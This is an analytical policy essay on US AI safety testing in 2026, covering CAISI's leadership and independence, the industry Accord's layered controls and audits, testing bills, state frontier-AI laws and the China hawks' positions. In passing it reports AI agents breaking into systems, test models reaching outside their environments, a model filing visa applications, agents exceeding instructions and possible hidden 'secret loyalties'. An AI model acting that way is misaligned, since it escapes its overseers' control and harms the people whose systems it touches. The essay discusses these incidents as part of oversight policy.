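In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but Burns lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. It is less clear whether Burns left the centre altogether. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, first reported that Burns would leave, then withdrew that statement.

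Chris Fall took over and resigned after about three months. His departure became public on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier. In November he was still running both NIST and the centre.

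An acting head who also has an agency to run has less time to defend a small centre when other officials want to take over its work. The Burns episode is more worrying for independence, because the next director will know that the White House can end an appointment within a week for reasons that have little to do with the candidate's ability.

### Managers at the White House

CAISI formally answers to the Commerce Secretary. But on 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about who manages the centre. According to that report, Secretary Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser) and Sean Cairncross (the National Cyber Director), to co-manage it. The source was a senior Commerce Department official.

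According to the same report, the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former government officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages. Both rely on unnamed sources and neither establishes that the three officials have moved, but both describe control shifting toward the White House.

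One of the two co-managers' offices has since changed hands. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's "AI czar", and in late November Clayton was also due to take temporary charge of the cyber office, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Kirsten Davies, the nominee for the permanent post, was awaiting Senate confirmation. It is unclear whether the co-manager's role belongs to the office or to Cairncross personally. If it belongs to the office, a civilian testing centre now answers in part to the head of American intelligence.

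### What stopped in June, and what continued

The instruction to pause public reports while agencies carried out the June order became public on 9 June. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave it. If Lutnick's invitation dates from April, Cairncross was already a co-manager of the centre by 9 June. Some officials thought the June order assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing.

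The record of what CAISI did next is much fuller than the word "halt" suggests.

| Work | After the June instruction |
|---|---|
| Testing of models | Continued |
| Reports on Chinese models | Resumed by 17 July, with further reports on 23 July and 17 September |
| Reports on a particular American model | None, but there had been none since the June 2025 renaming |
| Guidance | Practices for incidents with AI agents in October, a draft guide to measuring uplift in November |

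Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing continued. For Chinese models, the pause lasted 38 days at most. It may not have delayed anything, because CAISI did not finish assessing GLM-5.2, the next model it reported on, until 8 July.

The Associated Press said in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. CAISI's latest known report on a model dates from September, but it had earlier gone at least four months without publishing one, between December 2025 and May 2026.

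The instruction may have mattered more for American models, but outsiders can't tell whether it blocked a report or only confirmed existing practice. The July reports on Chinese models included some results for American models, so officials were not suppressing all such results.

Officials cited concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it, but a weak one for withholding overall scores. It also fits poorly with CAISI's later publication of the finding that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, never refused to develop exploits. That finding is more useful to a criminal than most results on a closed American model would be.

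Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

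According to the Associated Press, Congress asked about the missing reports in August. By then CAISI had published two reports on Chinese models since the pause, so the questions were probably about American models. If so, they concerned more than the pause, because CAISI had already gone more than a year without publishing a report on an American model.

### Does closeness to the White House help or harm?

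Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies, or make political decisions about hacking and biological weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests and its cuts to agencies undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI test result. The known interventions affected who ran the centre and what the public could read, including the agreements page that the Commerce Department deleted in May. But an official who wanted to spare a company embarrassment could leave a report unpublished, which is easier than changing a score and much harder for outsiders to notice.

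Political pressure could also make findings harsher. The administration removed a director partly for having worked at Anthropic, so it might welcome a bad result for that company. The one known case is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic says CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards in June while the government was still keeping the model off the market.

The same episode is the best argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House. The people in charge apparently took little notice of CAISI, and its tests are of little use if nobody with power has to hear the results. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that these tests had little effect on the outcome. The decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief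 of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

Britain's institute shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish unwelcome results. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The comparison with an American centre is only partly fair, since most of the companies the institute tests are American and British ministers have less reason to protect them. An American centre equally close to political leaders would face much stronger pressure to withhold such findings.

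Supporters of the move also hope for more money, but there is little sign of it so far. The White House's 2027 budget request proposed about $729 million for NIST's main research account, roughly $115 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's summary. Officials may have settled that request before the reported co-management began. Still, the public proposals to enlarge the centre have come from members of Congress, think tanks and OpenAI.

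The evidence that CAISI has gained influence is stronger. It wrote the October incident practices with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and Reuters reports that it has a part in the unpublished testing framework. Overall, closeness seems to have given CAISI more influence inside government but less control over what it tells everyone else. That trade-off may suit officials who need its advice, but it is bad for a hospital or bank deciding which model to trust.

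### What would protect the centre's independence?

The most basic protection would be a law that establishes CAISI and sets its duties. Those duties are not in statute now, so Lutnick could rename the centre and rewrite its tasks in a press statement. With a law in place, a later secretary would at least have to go back to Congress to make such changes.

Two other measures would address what happened in 2026. A fixed term could make it easier for the director to resist pressure, provided the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. A legal duty to publish would bar the centre from staying silent, but it would need exceptions for classified facts and for flaws that a developer has not yet fixed.

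The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give the testing centre a founding law but not the other two. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, working from a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| Protection | In the revised text of H.R. 9363? |
|---|---|
| Founding law | Yes, for five years, inside NIST |
| Fixed term for the director | No; the Commerce Secretary appoints the director |
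| Duty to publish test results | No; the director "may" publish them |
| Access to decision-makers | Yes; a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and a direct line to the National Security Council |
| Secure funding | No; permission for Congress to provide $20 million a year |
| Power over developers | None |

The wording on publication would still help a little because it gives the decision to the director, who could have cited it in June when White House officials told the centre to stop. But the administration can remove a director in four days, so citing it would take some courage.

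An earlier version of the text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the centre to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The revised text dropped that requirement but added that publications should go through NIST's usual internal reviews where the director finds this practicable. Neither version required the centre to publish its tests.

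The bill would also bar the centre from publishing any information a developer provides unless the developer consents. This is reasonable for trade secrets, and companies might otherwise share less. But the bill does not make clear whether this information includes scores that CAISI measures on a model the company has lent it. If it does, American developers could veto reports on their own models while Chinese developers of open-weight models could not, which would write the present imbalance in what the public can read into law.

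The $20 million would double the current appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide it each year. According to Transformer, a procedural rule kept the committee from going higher. Obernolte proposed one amendment to provide $100 million and another to lift the bill's limit of 15 experts hired outside the normal pay rules, but he withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding figure later. Members did add a task that isn't on CAISI's list, assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

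The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also have the centre certify the private auditors of AI companies, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Transformer wrote in July that the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress because of a clause overriding state laws.

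Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the commerce department to the energy, defence or state department, because the commerce department's mission is to promote business. The energy department has secure computers and experience with nuclear secrets. Moving the centre to the defence department would replace one conflict of interest with another, because the armed forces want to use the strongest models.

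The Federation of American Scientists' plan includes outside review of the centre, a protection that H.R. 9363 lacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would assess the centre after three years, and the National Academies would study whether its science was rigorous. Reviewers who could see unpublished results might notice if officials had softened or buried one, which the public cannot do now. The plan would also make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, so its author evidently thought the centre could be both close to the president and independent.

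H.R. 9363 needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

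## What has been tried beyond voluntary testing?

AI companies have signed a safety pledge, members of Congress have proposed compulsory tests, and three states have passed laws. By early December 2026 none of this had led to a compulsory government test of a frontier model. Companies face no penalty for breaking the pledge, and the federal bills have not passed. The state laws mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

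### The Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISI in May. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord.

Each company promised to set up four layers of controls and audits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

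- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to make its own assessment of whether the controls work.
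- **An independent committee of the board of directors** to oversee the other three, receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent tries to reach the open internet during a test. The software that blocks it and raises an alarm belongs to the first layer. The internal team might simulate an escape to see whether the alarm sounds. The auditor would run a similar check independently, and the board committee would hear about any failure and follow up on the repair.

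As written, the Accord covers more than the government's published tests do. It applies during training, before most of CAISI's known work begins, and it addresses models that misbehave without being told to. Mascellino connects that second provision to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments.

The outside audit is weaker than it sounds. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Because the company decides what it intends, a developer with poor controls that worked as designed could pass. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules written by others, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which may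 fill the gap in time, though they would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

An audit of controls also differs from a test of a model. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its hacking tests on schedule without testing how well the model hacks. The words "or evaluator" allow a company to hire someone who does test models, but the Accord doesn't require it.

The Accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. It gives officials no right to review the audits and doesn't require the companies to publish them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious that day, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

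A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Federal consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would be taking a risk. On 3 December the Justice Department also issued guidance for prosecutors who review compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance doesn't require testing, but a serious compliance programme can count in a company's favour if prosecutors investigate it. That gives a general counsel some reason to prefer a competent auditor to a lenient one.

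### Two deadlines

The Accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company now has to do.

| Date | What the company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
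| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Made public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Tried to convene independent board members to check its compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The sequence is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to audit against. The companies only "aim" to have a board committee meet in January, and if it does, the committee will probably hear about plans and appointments, with few if any audit findings.

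### The Super Intelligence Force

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October, is in charge of carrying out the Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. None of these officials comes from NIST.

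The Force's first act was to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately, a firmer demand than anything in the Accord. It did so after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

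They did not have a rule to enforce, however. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and discussed no new laws or regulations, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which by that count ends on 12 February 2027. In the meantime:

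- Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are to run a working group on the Accord.
- The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

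Michael's system may be the most useful of these. The day after the meeting, CAISI and two security agencies issued incident practices advising companies to notify the government when an agent exceeds its instructions, and the system would give companies somewhere to send those reports. The working group looks weaker than it did in October. Clayton was due to take temporary charge of the cyber office in late November, so one person may now hold both posts that were meant to lead the group.

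The Force is better placed than CAISI to get a chief executive's attention. If a company ignored it, the administration could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, or federal contracts. Both are blunt measures, and the Force has not publicly tied them to the Accord, so a company that misses the 31 December deadline can't know whether it risks a phone call or the loss of a product.

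### Bills that would compel a test

Members of Congress have been proposing mandatory review since before Trump returned to office. In December 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to conduct mandatory reviews of frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The AI Action Plan, released seven months after the bill was introduced, kept much the same short list of threats but did not make review mandatory.

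Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold from Biden's reporting rule, would have to take part.

Officials would run standardised and classified tests, and attack the models with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expect in real use. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model parameters on request. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The largest developers could afford that minimum, but deploying a covered model without complying would still be illegal. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress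 renewed it.

The bill also covers an unusually broad list of dangers. The department would look for weapons risks, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. CAISI's tasks leave out several of these. It is hard to see how a laboratory would test a model for its effect on the labour market, and the bill leaves the department to work out a method.

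The bill would require developers to submit to the tests and answer the department's requests, and the department would give each developer a formal report. But the bill sets no pass mark, and an alarming report would not by itself stop a release. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. Like the voluntary schemes, the bill would leave the response to a bad result to be decided later.

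Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give it access to a model at least 45 days before release. Executive Order 14409 sets no minimum access period. The bill would also require incident reports within 30 days, or within 72 hours for urgent threats. Early access is the more valuable provision because testers need time to look beyond their first impressions, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

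Forty-five days is more than long enough to run a suite of hacking puzzles, but far too short for a laboratory trial of how much a model helps a novice biologist. Developers would object that it is a long wait when rivals release new models every few weeks, and the delay would most hurt a developer that was only slightly ahead.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A kill switch shuts a system down, so it could limit the harm from a model that had already begun to misbehave. But somebody would first have to notice the misbehavior, and testing before release is one way to learn what to look for.

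### What happened in September 2026

The Senate came closest to acting in September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by mid-month Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs. A separate bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a broader bill, which Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the most likely means of action that year.

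The negotiators' draft would have let Washington block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No current federal scheme includes that power. The draft would also have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm, known as a duty of care, and overridden state AI laws.

The talks produced no bill that month. The senators disagreed about how far to go, and by 29 September it was unclear whether they could introduce a text before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Their report came out on the morning of the day Trump and the companies signed the Accord, so the signing can't have caused the stall. It did, however, give senators who preferred to wait an argument for waiting. At the White House that day, Vance praised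 the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

A Republican senator blocked Warner's bill by objecting to its passage without a recorded vote, which the Senate allows if no senator objects. It was one of two AI bills that objections stopped in the Senate that month. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

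An objection like this is poor evidence of what the Senate thinks, because a single senator can make one, and it only means that the bill must go through committee and debate like any other. A sponsor who asks for unanimous consent on a contested bill usually expects to fail and wants the objection on record. The stalled negotiations are better evidence that the votes were missing, because those senators were trying to agree. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) adds that Trump remained opposed to regulation, so even a bill that passed both chambers might have been vetoed.

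The House has been working on more modest legislation, including the AI Security and Innovation Act, which gives CAISI no power over developers. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would certify private auditors. This would fix one of the Accord's main faults, which is that a developer can hire anyone and call the result an independent audit. A safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

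### The state laws

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

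The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small amount for companies of this size. Violations include breaking the company's own published framework. A developer can still write a weak framework, but the promises it makes there are enforceable, unlike those in the Accord. If a company wrote its Accord commitments into its California framework, the state could fine it for abandoning them.

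New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration for these developers.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. Unlike the Accord's audits, these will follow a timetable that the companies cannot change. At the present pace, the models that the auditors examine will be several generations newer than today's.

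None of the three laws requires a government test. No state runs a laboratory like CAISI's, and a state could not easily judge a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, because the relevant facts are federal secrets. States can require a developer to disclose its own tests and then hold it to what it has published. The state laws therefore complement CAISI, which examines models before release but tells the public little about American ones.

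### Attempts to override the states

The AI industry and the Trump administration have argued that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. They have tried several times to override state AI laws, so far without success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a judge to strike the law down.

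The 2026 drafts offered defenders of state laws something in return for overriding them. The Great American AI Act would suspend state rules for three years while setting federal ones, and the Senate negotiators paired their override with the power to block unsafe models. The Senate trade might be worth making for someone who worries mainly about catastrophic risks, because the power to stop a dangerous release is stronger than anything in the state laws. An override backed only by voluntary testing would be a clear loss, because it would replace the main legal duties that now apply specifically to frontier developers with CAISI's agreements and the Accord.

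The complaint about a patchwork is weak for these three laws because they cover roughly the same few companies and require similar documents. A developer that reports every critical incident within New York's 72 hours will normally also meet California's 15-day limit. The complaint would be stronger if other states passed conflicting laws, for example by defining a frontier model in incompatible ways, and it is already stronger for the many state laws on uses of AI such as hiring.

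### The measures side by side

The table compares the main measures with CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409. A dash marks an uncertain term.

| Measure | Who tests or checks | Trigger | Timing | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, with other agencies | The developer's consent | Before and after release | No known duty | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | The developer's consent; "covered" status depends on a secret hacking threshold | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | No duty | None |
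| The Accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | Signing the Accord | During training and deployment | No duty | None |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, lapsed) | A Commerce Department review office | Developing a frontier model | Before release | — | — |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025, not passed) | The Energy Department | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Before deployment | Reports to the developer, a plan to Congress | At least $1 million a day |
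| Warner's AI Safety Board bill (blocked) | The board would get access | Releasing a model | 45 days before release | — | — |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk summary at release; incidents within 15 days | Framework and risk summaries | Up to $1 million a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
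| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | An independent auditor | Being a large frontier developer | Yearly audit from 2028 | — | — |

Only the bills would legally require companies to let the government test their models. Under the measures now in force, CAISI and the NSA have the expertise but need the companies' consent, while the states can impose fines but leave testing to the companies or their auditors.

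The differences between these triggers will matter more each year. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A dangerous model may fall below 10²⁶ operations, and a harmless one may exceed it. The NSA's secret threshold is based directly on ability, but only in hacking. A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork but may miss a small firm with a very capable model.

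### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any federal bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new majority's committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do so in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They could demand the unpublished testing framework, ask the six companies for their first audit reports, and question CAISI's scientists under oath about results the public has not seen. The administration could resist in court, and such cases can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. The companies would find it harder to refuse, since they have less claim to secrecy than the executive branch and more to lose from a public fight. The committees could therefore make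 public audits that the Accord lets the companies keep private.

The majority can also block legislation. Overriding state laws requires an act of Congress, so the Democrats can stop an override or demand concessions in exchange for their votes. The Senate can question nominees, such as the next National Cyber Director, before confirming them.

Congress would have to pass a law to make testing compulsory, establish CAISI in statute or require it to publish its results. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the president's signature. Congress could override a veto by Trump only with two-thirds of both houses, which would take many Republican votes. The president must also sign the bills that fund CAISI, but those are harder to veto because they fund the rest of the government too. A testing requirement attached to the yearly defence bill would be similarly hard to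 veto. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that it would still need the president's signature.

Trump has signed the Accord, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for safety frameworks to develop "through democratic institutions", Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Any of the signatories would find it awkward to oppose a bill that turned the four layers into law, with a penalty and a certified auditor. Such a bill would probably be the easiest binding measure to get past the president. It would make private audits compulsory, but government testing would remain voluntary unless Congress added a test of its own.

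## Where do China hawks stand on testing at home?

China hawks have no common position on testing American AI models. They treat China as the main rival of the United States and favour strong measures against it, above all limits on selling it advanced chips. Senator Josh Hawley, a hawkish Missouri Republican, wants compulsory tests. Several of his Republican colleagues put competition with China ahead of regulation. The members of Congress who have led the effort to restrict chip sales have no clear record on testing.

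China hawks and AI safety advocates agree on chip export controls. Some hawkish politicians disagree with safety advocates about rules for American companies, but others don't, so it is too simple to say that, beyond export controls, the two groups agree only on voluntary testing for security. That account also implies that hawks control AI policy, which they don't seem to do.

### The agreement on chips

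In mid-July 2026 three chip bills seemed likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, so that Congress could vote to block them. It would also ban sales of the most powerful chips for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track chips abroad to catch smugglers, and the MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chip-making equipment.

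*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the Indiana Republican reposted, called this "a big win for China hawks". Safety advocates welcomed it too, including the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, then wrote to House leaders asking them to keep all three bills in the final version.

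The agreement predates these bills. In July 2025 Nonnecke criticised the AI Action Plan for promoting exports that might include Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running trained models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Chinese developers with more chips would be stronger competitors.

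Hawks and safety advocates want the same chip export controls for somewhat different reasons. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Safety advocates can share that fear and also hope that a longer American lead would give developers time to slow down and test. Hawks may not want to use the lead that way, so the two groups could disagree over testing.

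### The race argument

The usual argument against domestic rules is that they would slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up. Most Republicans at a hearing on 30 September made roughly this argument, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the country had to stay competitive in AI.

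CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* quotes a related worry from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. He argued that if American AI becomes much harder to develop or deploy, users may turn to foreign systems that are "less transparent and less governable". Anyone can download the best Chinese models, so users would have an alternative.

CAISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best Chinese model was about six months behind. Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give officials access to a model 45 days before release. In the worst case, where a developer had a finished model and simply waited, the US lead in released models would shrink from six months to four and a half. The company could train its next model while officials tested the last, so the loss would not grow with each new model.

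Chip sales could matter much more than a 45-day test. Khawam calculates that the administration's January 2026 rule would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200 chips, about twice what Chinese factories are expected to make that year. That would roughly triple China's new supply. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States.

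### The security argument for compulsory tests

Hawley reaches the opposite conclusion from Ernst and Scott. In a *Washington Post* opinion piece on 29 September, he called for mandatory tests before deployment on national security grounds, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Earlier that month, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that recent break-ins by AI agents left no doubt that the agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They added in the letter, which Solender obtained, that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

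On this view, an untested model is a security failure no matter who built it. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, gives an example from the work of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology think tank. If the government lets untested agents onto its systems, some might have "secret loyalties", meaning that they covertly serve someone other than their user. CAISI already has to look for hidden behaviour in Chinese models. A disloyal employee or a foreign spy could plant the same behaviour in an American model, which federal agencies are more likely to use.

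The risk of model theft gives hawks another reason to want domestic rules. A rival needs far more chips to train a frontier model than to run a stolen copy, so chip controls achieve much less if the model is easy to steal. However, testing a model's abilities doesn't show how well its developer protects it, and lending the model to the government creates another copy to protect. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for inspecting companies' security than for testing their models.

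### What safety advocates give up

Safety advocates have had some success by talking about security, since government testing survived a change of president and testers still get access to unreleased models. But this approach has also limited federal testers to a narrow list of risks.

China hawks don't always insist on limiting tests to national security. Senator Hawley, a China hawk, is the lead sponsor of a testing bill with Senator Blumenthal that covers much more than security and is one of the broadest proposals in Congress. The narrow list of risks to test for comes from the administration.

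### The records

The table shows where twelve people and groups stand on both questions, based on votes, bills and public statements. A dash marks an unclear position.

| Person or group | Selling advanced AI chips to China | Binding tests at home |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Against: bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, January 2025 | For: testing bill, September 2025; opinion piece, 29 September 2026 |
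| Mark Warner, Democratic senator | — | For: AI Safety Board bill, 29 September 2026 |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | — | Blocked Warner's bill, 29 September 2026, while negotiating one of his own |
| John Kennedy, Republican senator | — | Unclear: his September 2026 bill requires a kill switch, not a test |
| Rand Paul, Republican senator | — | Unclear: blocked Kennedy's bill, September 2026 |
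| Jim Banks, Republican senator | Against: GAIN AI Act, October 2025; AI OVERWATCH Act, July 2026 | — |
| Brian Mast, Republican representative | Against: AI OVERWATCH Act, 21 January 2026 | — |
| President Trump | For some chips: H200 decision, December 2025 | Against: voluntary order, 2 June 2026; "hoax" post, 14 September 2026 |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | For, with conditions: testimony, February 2026 | Promised voluntary agreements, 3 June 2025 |
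| David Sacks, White House AI adviser at the time | For: criticised the AI OVERWATCH Act, winter of 2025–26 | — |
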